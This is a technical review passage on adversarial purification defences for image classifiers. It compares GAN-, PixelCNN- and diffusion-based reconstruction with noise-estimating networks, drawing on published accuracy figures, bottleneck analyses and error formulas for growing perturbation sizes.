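The defender has only the attacked image, so the search tries to match that. It relies on G being able to produce the clean image but not the perturbation. In theory, a fully trained generator meets the first condition, since the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generated one tends to zero. In practice, GANs are hard to train, and Samangouei and colleagues warn that a poor one lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Lin, Pfister and Zhang (2019), in *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation*, still considered ImageNet extremely difficult for a GAN. *LightPure* (2024) lists mode collapse, a common problem where the generator produces only a few kinds of image, among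 the weaknesses of GAN purifiers.

Accuracy on clean images rises with the number of search steps, L, but accuracy under FGSM peaks and then falls, because a long search begins to fit the perturbation as well as the image. The number of starting points matters even more, since a search from one start often gets stuck.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, stay much closer to the incoming image. They train a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it in reading order. Multiplying all these predictions gives a probability for the whole image, and the defence looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the incoming one:

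maximise p(x̂), with no value of x̂ more than ε_defend from x'

Finding the exact maximum would take far too long, and the gradient-based optimiser they tried usually made images less probable. They instead go through the image one value at a time and pick the most probable value in the allowed range. If the input value is 128 and ε_defend is 16, they pick a value from 112 to 144. Each later prediction uses the values already chosen, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the image.

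On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues kept ε_defend at 16 and attacked a ResNet classifier at ε = 8, using attacks that did not account for PixelDefend. The defence raised accuracy from 0% to 46% under BIM, an iterated form of FGSM that they equate with PGD, and from 0% to 78% under the C&W attack. The paper's headline improvement, from 32% to 70% against the strongest attack, came from putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier. With the ordinary classifier, the lowest accuracy was 46%. Lin and colleagues cite a later attack, designed around the defence, that reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

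The limit ε_defend has to exceed the attack's ε, which the defender doesn't know. If it is much too large, every input turns into the same picture, the most probable image under the model. Song and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if the PixelCNN already finds it probable enough. They set the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, so this version is no longer independent of the attack.

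*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) runs the same search as Defense-GAN with a diffusion model as the generator. The model starts from pure noise, which the defence adjusts so that the finished image resembles the incoming one. This starting noise has as many values as the image, so it is not a bottleneck. The search probably avoids copying the perturbation because it takes only five gradient steps.

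On MNIST, DiffDefense raised accuracy under PGD from 5.81% to 95.94% and barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 99.14% to 99.06%. Silva and colleagues call it superior to Defense-GAN, but their measurements under FGSM at ε = 77 show a small difference:

| Method | Steps L | Starts R | Seconds per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 100 | 1 | 0.273 | 50.11% |
| Defense-GAN | 100 | 10 | 0.338 | 89.11% |
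| Defense-GAN | 200 | 10 | 0.675 | 91.55% |
| DiffDefense | 5 | 1 | 0.280 | 87.78% |
| DiffDefense | 5 | 5 | 0.280 | 89.95% |

DiffDefense is faster than Defense-GAN at similar accuracy, but Defense-GAN is slightly more accurate when given twice the time. Silva and colleagues tested only on MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format, so their results don't show how well the search would work on photographs.

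### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the purifier from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, doesn't search at all. Its procedure has five steps:

1. Take a diffusion model trained on clean images.
2. Choose a step t*, which sets how much noise to add.
3. Mix the incoming image with Gaussian noise n of standard deviation 1: xₜ* = √ᾱ · x' + √(1 − ᾱ) · n
4. Run the model's reverse process from t* back to zero.
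5. Pass the result to the classifier.

ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where one unit equals 127.5 ordinary levels. If ᾱ is 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels, while an adversarial change of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6. The much larger random changes hide the perturbation, but the main shapes survive because they extend over many pixels.

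In the common discrete form, each reverse step computes

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · n̂) + σₜ · w

Here n̂ is the network's prediction of the noise in xₜ, αₜ is a number slightly below 1, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step t. The last term adds a little fresh noise w, scaled by σₜ.

This looks like noise estimation, but the network predicts the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation. It has never seen an attack. In fact, a perfect prediction of the defender's noise would ruin the defence. If n̂ equalled n, subtracting it in a single step and rescaling would return x', the attacked image. To return the clean image, the network would have to output

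n̂ = n + √(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)) · d

With ᾱ = 0.9, the factor in front of d is 3. A perturbation of 8 levels is 0.063 on the model's scale, so the prediction has to differ from the true noise by 0.19, compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. The network makes roughly this error because it was trained on noisy versions of clean images. It treats whatever doesn't fit a clean image as noise, and that includes much of the perturbation.

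*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise hides the object along with the attack, but too little leaves the perturbation in place. According to *LightPure*, DiffPure adds noise for only 7.5% to 15% of the steps needed to generate an image from scratch, depending on the dataset.

Later papers disagree about whether to use this partial noising. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) leaves out step 3 because the added noise may change what the image shows. The reverse process still adds noise at every step, and the paper reports better robustness for DiffPure without the initial noise. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes the opposite approach, which starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. The stated reason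 is that a partly noised image still contains corrupted structures, which can trap the reverse process.

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) also guides each reverse step towards the incoming image, to limit random changes. If that image has been attacked, the guidance can rebuild the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by guiding towards a point a short random distance from the incoming image and by stopping the guidance before the last step. When they continued it to the last step, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

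### Purification as inference

The methods so far all look for an image that is close to the incoming one and also plausible as a clean image. *TARO* writes this as a problem of inference, finding the clean image x that is most probable given x':

x̂ = argmin over x of F(x, x') + λ · R(x)

F is the fidelity term, which grows as x moves away from the attacked image. R is the image prior, which is large for images unlike the clean ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. Defense-GAN fits this scheme if R is infinite for every image its generator G can't produce, and PixelDefend fits it if F is zero within ε_defend of the attacked image and infinite beyond that.

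The balance between the two terms depends on the image content around each pixel. Suppose a pixel has a value of 128 in the attacked image, and the fidelity term allows for errors with a standard deviation of 8. In a smooth patch of sky, the prior might have a mean of 119 and a standard deviation of 4, so the best compromise is 120.8. In grass, the prior might have the same mean but a standard deviation of 16, so the best compromise is 126.2. The attack therefore survives best in textured areas, where the prior only weakly constrains individual pixels.

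A diffusion model can serve as the prior without ever computing the probability of an image. If D(y, σ) is its cleaned-up version of an image y with noise of size σ, then

D(y, σ) − y = σ² · ∇ log p_σ(y)

The correction that the denoiser makes points in the direction in which images become more probable. *TARO* uses two such corrections at once. In every round it makes two noisy copies of the current image, one with more noise than the other, and denoises both. The result from the noisier copy, u_c, is smooth and contains less of the attack. The result from the other copy, u_f, has more detail but may keep some of the perturbation. The method then moves the image towards the target

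u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

At γ = 1 the target is the detailed version, and above 1 the target exaggerates the detail. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 82.28% at γ = 0.5 and 93.09% at γ = 1.5. Robust accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack also peaked at γ = 1.5. It dropped to 55.79% at γ = 3, so too much detail brings the perturbation back or makes the target unstable.

The basic version has no explicit fidelity term. It keeps the result close to the attacked image x' by starting there and taking a limited number of steps, usually 20. A builder can add a fidelity term trained to model perturbations, but the training requires attacked images.

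### Fitting an untrained network to one image

Lin and colleagues use no training set at all. They build on the deep image prior, a technique that Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky published in 2018. A convolutional network h with random weights w receives fixed random noise z as input, and the defence adjusts the weights until the output matches one image, the attacked one:

minimise over w: ‖h(z; w) − x'‖²

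If the fitting ran to the end, the output would be the attacked image x'. But the network learns the regular structure of a picture sooner than its fine irregularities. Lin and colleagues tracked the output during fitting and found that it first approached the clean image, at which stage a classifier labelled it correctly. Later the output drifted towards the attacked image, and the classifier gave the wrong label again.

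The defender can't see when the output is closest to the clean image, so the fitting has to become less sensitive to the stopping time. Their method, RIDE, makes three changes:

- The network takes the image itself as input, and every step adds fresh Gaussian noise to both the input and the target, so exact copying no longer pays.
- Dropout switches off a random half of the values in some layers at each step.
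- After every 2,000 steps, the target moves a tenth of the way towards the network's current output. There are five rounds, and in the last one the target is still about two-thirds attacked image.

The added noise helped most, followed by the moving target. A U-Net, whose skip connections carry fine detail past the middle layers, scored about 8% lower than a plain eight-layer network.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, RIDE raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 47.6%, compared with 77.3% without an attack. The attack did not take the defence into account. Simple smoothing with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reached only 25.1%. However, RIDE is slow, taking about 140 seconds per image.

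### Masking patches and filling them in

Liu and colleagues hide parts of the image and have a network fill them in from the rest. Their method, IMPure, works on patches of 16 × 16 pixels:

1. Divide the patches into several groups spread across the image.
2. Encode each group separately, so that a perturbation in one can't affect the code of another.
3. Hide one group, and let a decoder rebuild it from the other groups.
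4. Repeat this for every group, then put the rebuilt patches together.

The recovered image then consists entirely of rebuilt patches. Liu and colleagues argue that the perturbation remaining in a recovered patch comes mainly from the patch at the same position in the attacked image and from patches that look similar. Masking deals with the first source. The second is a problem in an image of a tiled roof, for example, where the attack may have changed every tile in the same way and the network copies the change from one tile to the next. To prepare the network for this, Liu and colleagues mix parts of the attacked image back into its output during training, and penalise it if an image-recognition network no longer recognises the mixture correctly.

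Their evidence for this explanation is indirect because it comes from comparing the accuracy of different versions. A builder could test the explanation by perturbing one patch at a time and checking which patches of the recovered image change.

Hiding patches completely gave the lowest accuracy on clean images and under most attacks, although it did best against one of the strongest, an iterated FGSM that uses momentum and randomly resized inputs to transfer well. The final version therefore adds random noise to the patches and their codes instead of removing them, so some information about each patch remains.

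Unlike the other methods here, IMPure trains on attacked images, which come from nine kinds of attack at ε = 16. For a ResNet classifier on ImageNet, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0.74% to 75.70%. Accuracy under the strong transfer attack rose from 2.26% to 57.52%, but only to 47.46% when that attack was missing from the training set. Part of this gap may come from the shorter training in the second experiment. A model that learns from known attacks still depends on them, even if it reconstructs the whole image.

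### How reconstruction fails, and how to check

Reconstruction often loses fine detail, which lowers accuracy on clean images. IMPure lowered it from 100% to 87.5% on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and PixelDefend lowered it from 92% to about 85% on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet examples of Nguyen and colleagues, an ordinary diffusion purifier loses the stick of bamboo in a panda's paws at moderate noise and the panda itself at high noise. To check for this problem, one can run clean images through the defence, measure the accuracy, and look at the difference between each image and its reconstruction. If outlines of the object show up in the difference, the model is discarding detail that the classifier needs. One can also retrain the classifier on reconstructed images. A large improvement would mean that the reconstructions differ systematically from real images. Samangouei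 and colleagues found that retraining made little difference on MNIST, as it should when reconstructions are good.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate how a generative model can produce an image of the wrong class, using a dataset with only two values, 1 and −1. A sample starts at 1, the defender adds noise, and the reverse process moves the sample to the nearer value. If the reverse process adds no noise of its own, the sample ends at −1 whenever the initial noise pushes it below zero. That happens 2% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% at 1 and 31% at 2. Both values are valid samples, so a measure of realism can't detect the error. To find such errors, a builder can compare the classifier's labels for clean images before and after reconstruction, then use the classifier's confidence to sort the images whose labels changed. Blurred images tend to get uncertain labels,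 while clear images of the wrong object tend to get confident ones. People should then compare the confident cases with the originals.

The perturbation may also pass through with the picture, for instance after too many search steps or too strong a pull towards the incoming image. Comparing the output with the clean image mixes this problem with lost detail. It is better to reconstruct both the clean and the attacked version, using the same random numbers, and to measure how much of d appears in the difference:

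c = Σ (G(x') − G(x)) · d / Σ d²

A value of 0 means nothing recognisable as d came through, and 1 means all of it did. For the linear autoencoder, c is ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖², the surviving share of the perturbation. Measuring c for different numbers of steps shows when copying begins.

Defences that use random numbers can give different labels for the same image. Defense-GAN uses random starting points, and diffusion purifiers use randomness in every noising and denoising step. Evaluators can measure the effect by processing each image perhaps 20 times and reporting how often the label changes, along with the average accuracy. This matters for security because an attacker can resubmit an image. If an attacked image gets past the defence on 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote over several runs makes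 the label more stable but multiplies the computation.

Speed varies by a factor of thousands. These are the published times, measured on different processors:

| Method | Images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| TARO, 5 steps, 128 images at once | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 |
| DiffDefense | MNIST | 0.28 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 4.13 |
| RIDE | ImageNet | 140 |

The speed figure for TARO is an average over a large batch and was measured with 5 steps, while most of its accuracy tests used 20. A system that receives images one at a time can't spread the work across a batch. Builders should time single images at full resolution on the hardware they will use, with the same settings as in the accuracy tests.

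Several of these methods also provide a warning at run time, which a network that outputs only a perturbation estimate lacks. In Defense-GAN and DiffDefense the warning is the reconstruction error, ‖G(z*) − x'‖². It tends to be larger for attacked images because the generator can't produce them as closely. Song and colleagues use the probability of the image instead. They count the training images that the PixelCNN finds no more probable than the incoming one, and compute

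p = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

where T is that count and N the size of the training set. If only 99 of 50,000 training images are as improbable as the incoming one, p is 0.002 and the image is suspicious.

Neither signal proves an attack. Harmless random noise also makes an image improbable, and a perturbation that makes an image more probable is hard to detect. Samangouei and colleagues found that very small perturbations were difficult to catch without many false alarms. In their tests, detection improved with longer searches, but recovery got worse beyond a certain length, so a system that does both may need a separate search length for each.

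## What the choice of output changes in training

A recovery network can learn to output either the perturbation or the whole image. The training loss alone gives no reason to prefer one. The differences depend on what the network outputs before training and how much information its layers preserve.

### Why the two outputs are equivalent on paper

When a network's perturbation estimate d̂ is subtracted from the attacked image x', the error in the recovered image, x̂ − x, equals d − d̂. This is the error in the perturbation estimate with its sign reversed, so the mean squared error is the same for both. Any reconstruction model G also gives a perturbation estimate, d̂ = x' − G(x'), and subtracting any perturbation estimate from x' gives a reconstructed image.

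The ideal answers match as well. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possibilities, weighted by their probability given x'. This is E[x | x'] for the clean image. As x' is known,

E[d | x'] = x' − E[x | x']

For the pixel with a 75% chance of having gone up by 8 and a 25% chance of having gone down by 8, the best estimate of the perturbation was 4. If that pixel arrives as 128, its clean value is either 120 or 136, and the probability-weighted average is 124, which equals 128 − 4.

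Diffusion models have the same property. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can predict the noise, the clean image or a mixture of them, and that each prediction can be converted into the others. It treats the choice as a matter of implementation and stability.

However, the conversion in a diffusion model can magnify errors. If the noisy image is z = t · x + (1 − t) · n, where n is Gaussian noise and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), a noise prediction n̂ gives the image

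x̂ = (z − (1 − t) · n̂) / t

Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* that computing the clean image from the predicted noise n̂ multiplies the error in n̂ by (1 − t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1. Subtracting an adversarial perturbation doesn't multiply the error this way, so some of the problems with noise prediction in diffusion models can't occur in recovery.

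### What the network outputs by default

An untrained network usually outputs values near zero. A noise estimator therefore begins by returning the attacked image almost unchanged, with a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB at ε = 8. A reconstruction network begins with a black image, or a uniform grey one if the pixel scale is centred on zero. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, even the best uniform image has a mean squared error of 3,600 and a PSNR of only 12.6 dB.

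The noise estimator starts training much closer to the clean image than the reconstruction network does, but it starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong. After training, a network still tends to output values closer to zero if it can't identify the perturbation or if its training penalised large weights. A noise estimator then fails to remove the attack, while a reconstruction network loses part of the picture.

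Martin, Gagneux and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a measure of difficulty. They take the part of the answer that the formula supplies without the network (nothing for reconstruction, x' for noise estimation) and compute its average squared distance from the ideal answer. The network has to learn the rest. They do this separately for each direction, meaning a fixed pattern of light and dark across the image. If images vary along a direction with variance λ, the noise has variance s², and both are Gaussian and independent, the amounts left to learn are

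reconstruction: λ² / (λ + s²)

noise estimation: s⁴ / (λ + s²)

With s² = 64, the variance of a perturbation that moves every value by 8, some illustrative image variances give these results:

| Kind of pattern | Image variance λ | Left for reconstruction | Left for noise estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shading | 3,600 | 3,537 | 1.1 |
| Medium detail | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Very fine texture | 4 | 0.24 | 60 |

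A network has less to learn from estimating the noise in directions where the image varies more than the noise, and less to learn from reconstructing the image in the other directions. Martin and colleagues tested this rule on artificial Gaussian data with 1,024 directions, training one network to output the data and another to output the noise. In each direction, one network overtook the other at almost exactly the predicted noise level. They also built hybrid networks that output the image in some directions and the noise in others. On photographs of faces, the hybrids performed about as well as the better single output over a millionfold range of signal-to-noise ratios.

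### How much information the output requires

*Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) gives the main argument for outputting the image. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so researchers often assume that natural images lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Gaussian noise spreads over every dimension, so a network that outputs the noise has to preserve all of it through every layer. A network that outputs the image can discard whatever lies off the manifold.

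Li and He tested how the choice of output affects a small generator, a network that turns noise into new samples. The network had five layers with 256 hidden units. They placed two-dimensional data at a random angle inside a space of 2, 8, 16 or 512 dimensions, then trained the network to predict the clean data, the noise, or the velocity (the clean data minus the noise), using the same loss each time. Only clean-data prediction kept working as the space grew. The other two worked poorly at 16 dimensions and failed completely at 512, where the hidden layers were narrower than the input.

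They then trained image generators on ImageNet, using a transformer that cuts each image into square patches and processes each patch as a list of numbers. The scores are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the features a recognition network computes for generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

| Image size | Values per patch | Predicting the image | Predicting the noise | Predicting the velocity |
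|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 48 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| 256 × 256 | 768 | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |

The network is 768 units wide whether each patch has 48 values or 768. At 48 values, it has ample capacity to represent the noise, so the choice of output hardly matters. At 768 values, it has no spare capacity and noise prediction fails, and changing the loss or the amount of noise in training did not fix this. Narrowing the network's first layer improved the image-predicting version's FID by up to 1.3.

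Two later papers support the argument. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) repeats the comparison for single-step generators. At 768 values per patch, it reports an FID of 9.56 for image prediction and 164.89 for velocity prediction. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) reports that 129 of the 1,024 directions in an image-recognition network's features account for 90% of the variation, so most of the noise in a velocity target lies in directions that carry little information about the image.

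Martin and colleagues dispute the explanation. In the toy experiment, each extra dimension added noise but no signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio fell. When they held that ratio constant, the number of dimensions made little difference. When they fixed the space at 256 dimensions and varied the ratio from 0.01 to 100, the ranking of the targets changed, and higher ratios favoured noise and velocity prediction. An image with a variance of 3,600 and a perturbation with a variance of 64 have a ratio of about 56. On this measure, attacked images are well inside the range where predicting the noise should work.

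### The cost of a bottleneck

Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, calculates how much a narrow layer costs. Suppose a patch has D values and the first layer reduces them to m numbers by weighted sums. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are D − m directions in which the patch can change without changing any of the m numbers.
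2. The noise has a component in those directions, and the rest of the network never receives it.
3. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions has independent components, so the part that gets through gives no clue to the missing part.
4. The best estimate of the missing part is therefore zero, and its expected squared error is its full variance, which is 1 per direction.

The total error of a noise prediction is then at least

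E‖n̂ − n‖² ≥ D − m

A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has D = 768 values. If the narrow layer has a width of m = 128, the network loses at least 640 of the 768 units of noise variance, or 83.3%, and no later layer can recover them. Kim trained such a network on ImageNet and measured an error of 0.834 per value, just above the minimum of 0.833. In a separate test, adding a nonlinear step after the narrow layer made no real difference.

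Image prediction avoids this minimum if clean images occupy few dimensions. On Kim's artificial data, its error stayed between 11.4 and 12.5 when m was at least the true dimension of the data, and rose to between 15.9 and 17.1 when m was smaller. The low error required a first layer that had learned which directions to keep. For two-dimensional data in a 128-dimensional space, with m = 2, a random first layer gave an error of 24.9, compared with 11.4 for a learned one.

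A bottleneck harms recovery differently depending on what the network outputs. A noise estimator outputs zero in the directions the bottleneck discards, so both the fine detail and the perturbation in those directions remain in the recovered image. A reconstruction network instead fills those directions with an average, which removes both. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) reports this loss of image features in a denoising autoencoder.

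For a rough comparison of the two losses, take the same patch with m = 128, a perturbation of variance 64 spread evenly over all directions, and networks that make no mistakes in the directions they keep. The noise estimator leaves 640/768 of the perturbation, a squared error of 53.3 per value, so it improves the PSNR by only 0.8 dB. The reconstruction network's error is the image variance it discards. If the total is 3,600, discarding 1% gives an error of 36, and discarding 2% gives 72, which is worse than leaving the attack in place. Reconstruction therefore has the lower error only if the 128 numbers preserve at least 98.5% of the image's variance. In image generation, the noise is often as strong as the image, so losing a little detail matters much less.

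### Why noise prediction works in U-Nets

Results from early diffusion models suggest the opposite. According to Li and He, DDPM, the 2020 model that popularised diffusion, worked substantially better when it predicted noise rather than images. Those early models used U-Nets, whose skip connections give the output layers information about every direction, so the D − m minimum does not apply to them.

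Kim's measurements on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, show how much this matters. These are squared errors in the recovered image, after conversion where necessary, with the same type of loss throughout:

| Network | Predicting the image | Predicting the noise |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.0463 | 0.0467 |
| Transformer, 192 values per patch reduced to 128 | 0.048 | 5.852 |
| Transformer, 192 values per patch expanded to 256 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

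Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Flow Matching*, compared outputs at separate noise levels, which makes their results easier to relate to attacks. Their lowest level, t = 0.95, corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 6.7 pixel levels if pixels run from −1 to 1, close to an attack at ε = 8. With the best loss weighting, their U-Nets reached these PSNRs:

| Dataset | Predicting the image | Predicting the noise | Predicting the velocity |
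|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.45 dB | 37.53 dB | 37.53 dB |
| CelebA (faces, 64 × 64) | 39.05 dB | 39.49 dB | 39.44 dB |

Predicting the noise works slightly better on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues also found that their denoiser did better when it output the noise. That network was not a U-Net, but it had no narrow layer either.

Gagneux and colleagues also found that patch size determines which output works better in transformers. With the smallest patches they tried, velocity prediction had the better FID, 12.21 against 19.16 for image prediction. With the largest, velocity prediction failed, with an FID of 322.08 against 79.11. Raising the resolution of the faces to 128 × 128 did not harm velocity prediction in a U-Net, but with few training images, predicting the clean image was much better even in a U-Net. Builders with few clean images therefore have reason to try both outputs.

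A skip connection from the input straight to the output is not enough to avoid a bottleneck. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* tests three versions of this shortcut, each adding a multiple of the noisy input to the network's output. Their FIDs were 13.81, 14.43 and 34.61, all worse than the 3.53 for direct image prediction. The shortcut supplies the noisy image, but the network still has to produce the noise to be removed. In the denoising U-Net of Liao and colleagues, the lateral connections between encoder and decoder bypass the bottleneck.

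### Do these results apply to adversarial perturbations?

The experiments above used Gaussian noise, which is independent of the image and equally strong in every direction. Adversarial perturbations have neither property, so *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) trains its purifier specifically on adversarial noise.

Part of Kim's proof holds for any target. The squared error is at least the uncertainty that remains about the discarded part after the network receives the m numbers. This uncertainty is D − m for Gaussian noise, but it could be much smaller for an adversarial perturbation.

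The perturbation may have structure. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) finds that perturbations largely occupy a few dominant directions. If all attacks on a classifier shared the same 50 directions, a layer of width 128 could preserve them and still have room for the image. But a fixed layer needs directions common to many images, and a perturbation can be simple within one image without resembling the perturbations of other images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) is more relevant here because it collects the classifier's gradients at many images and explains why their leading directions contain successful perturbations. This means an attacker could stay within those directions, but the paper doesn't show that PGD does.

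The narrow layer must also keep the perturbation separate from the image. *Subspace Defense* (2024) found little overlap between the directions of clean features and those of perturbations, but it measured both inside a text classifier, so the result may not hold for pixels.

The other reason is that the perturbation d depends on the image. An FGSM perturbation depends only on ε, the image, its label and the classifier's weights. If the m numbers were enough to determine the clean image and its label, they would also determine d, even if d changed every pixel, and the minimum error would be zero. In practice, the network would have to learn to reproduce the classifier's gradient, and small errors in its estimate of the image could flip many of the gradient's signs. PGD's random starting point adds some uncertainty that no network can remove.

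If an attacker changes the image only in directions the bottleneck discards, the m numbers stay the same, and so does d̂, so the whole change reaches the classifier. A reconstruction network with the same first layer returns exactly the same image as before. With D = 768 and m = 128, a noise estimator without lateral connections leaves 640 directions per patch undefended, whatever attacks it trained on, although an attacker still has to find a change in those directions that fools the classifier.

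Existing comparisons of recovery models don't settle how large the effect is. The autoencoder and the U-Net of Liao and colleagues differ in their lateral connections as well as in their outputs, so either could explain a difference between them. A decisive experiment would repeat Kim's bottleneck test on attacked images. At each of several widths, from perhaps 16 to 768, the experimenter would train two networks that differ only in their output, with the same loss on the recovered image. The training and test images would carry one of three perturbations, all with the same mean squared size:

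- Gaussian noise;
- PGD perturbations, each on the image it was computed for;
- the same PGD perturbations, shuffled among the images.

Shuffling the perturbations keeps any structure they share but breaks the link between each one and its image. All the networks should use the same frozen first layer, as in some of Kim's runs, so that they discard the same directions. The experimenter would then measure the noise estimator's error in only those directions.

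If the error is as high for PGD as for Gaussian noise, Kim's minimum applies to attacks almost unchanged. If the error is lower for PGD even when the perturbations are shuffled among images, the network is using structure the perturbations share. If it is lower only when each perturbation is added to the image it was computed for, the network is inferring the attack from the image. Repeating the experiment with lateral connections would show whether the bottleneck caused any gap between the two outputs, since such a gap should then nearly disappear.

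## How each approach behaves as the perturbation grows

In the most detailed published comparison, the pixel errors of the two approaches don't cross as the perturbation size ε grows, but their accuracies do for one kind of attack. In theory, the errors should cross too. A noise estimator has more to remove when the perturbation is larger, so its error should grow with ε. A reconstruction model loses some detail from every image, attacked or not, so its error should start high and stay about the same. If the errors did cross, a defender able to judge the size of an attack could switch methods at that point.

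### A formula for the error

Suppose an attack moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. A noise estimator removes part of the change and leaves a fraction r, which is 1 − k if k is the slope of its estimates against the true perturbation. It also makes mistakes unrelated to the attack, such as the pattern it adds to clean images. If a is the root-mean-square size of those mistakes, the squares add up:

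noise estimation: error² = a² + r² · ε²

For a reconstruction model, let b be the error on clean images and q the share of the perturbation's squared size that passes through:

image reconstruction: error² = b² + q · ε²

In the linear autoencoder, q is exactly ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖². The simple expectation of a flat curve amounts to assuming that q is zero. The curves cross at

ε = √((b² − a²) / (r² − q))

With a = 2, b = 6, r = 0.5 and q = 0, the two error curves cross at ε = 11.3. If a twelfth of the perturbation's squared size gets through the reconstruction model (q = 1/12), they cross at ε = 13.9. If the noise estimator also improves to r = 0.25, r² is smaller than q, so the curves never cross and noise estimation has the lower error at every perturbation size.

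The formula also gives the perturbation size above which recovery reduces the pixel error. An untreated image has an error of ε, so a noise estimator brings the image closer to the original only if ε is above a/√(1 − r²). In the first example, this threshold is 2.3 for the noise estimator and 6 for the reconstruction model. For attacks below a method's threshold, and for clean images, the output is further from the original than the input was.

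The formula's main weakness is that it treats r as a constant. A network learns to remove perturbations of the sizes in its training set, and r may rise sharply outside that range.

### The autoencoder and the U-Net

Liao and colleagues tested their autoencoder, which outputs the image, and their denoising U-Net, which outputs the perturbation, on the same 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked the classifier using FGSM on Inception v3 and four-step FGSM on three networks, one of which was Inception v3. The transferred attacks used the same two methods on Inception v4.

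| | Clean | On the classifier, ε = 4 | On the classifier, ε = 16 | Transferred, ε = 4 | Transferred, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel error** | | | | | |
| No defence | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 0.0176 | 0.0451 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 0.0369 |
| U-Net | 0.0150 | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 0.0140 | 0.0181 |
| **Accuracy** | | | | | |
| No defence | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
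| Autoencoder | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| U-Net | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |

The pixel errors don't fit a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. On the −1 to 1 scale, FGSM alone should bring the untreated average at ε = 16 to about 0.06. Comparisons within the table don't depend on the scale.

As expected, the autoencoder's error stays constant as the perturbation grows. The autoencoder doubles the pixel error of an image attacked at ε = 4 but reduces it by about 18% at ε = 16, so it begins to help somewhere between those sizes.

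The U-Net's error also barely changes as ε grows, which doesn't follow from the simple expectation. For attacks on the classifier, it removes 21% of the pixel error at ε = 4 and 62% at ε = 16. Most of its remaining error arises even without an attack, since it changes clean images by 0.0150. The training set may explain why it does relatively better on large perturbations. Liao and colleagues drew ε evenly from 1 to 16, and the values from 9 to 16 account for 74% of the sum of all 16 values. A network that minimises average pixel error therefore gains most by handling large perturbations well.

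The two error curves don't cross in this range, and extending them doesn't reliably show where they would. A straight line through the U-Net's errors at ε = 4 and 16 would meet the autoencoder's curve at about ε = 114, while fitting the squared-error formula to the same two points gives about 60. Both values are far outside the training range, and the U-Net may fail at a much smaller ε.

The accuracy results differ by kind of attack. For attacks on the classifier, accuracy with the U-Net is 17 points higher than with the autoencoder on clean images but 31 points lower at ε = 4, so the accuracy curves cross at some smaller ε. The autoencoder is still more accurate at ε = 16, where the U-Net does slightly worse than no defence. The U-Net is less accurate on these attacked images despite its lower pixel error because the classifier's layers amplify what remains of the perturbation.

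Against transferred attacks, the U-Net outperforms the autoencoder at every perturbation size, but its lead shrinks from 17.0 points on clean images to 11.6 at ε = 4 and 6.9 at ε = 16. At ε = 4, the autoencoder lowers accuracy from 61.2% to 55.9% because the detail it loses does more harm than the attack. At ε = 16, it raises accuracy from 41.0% to 48.8%.

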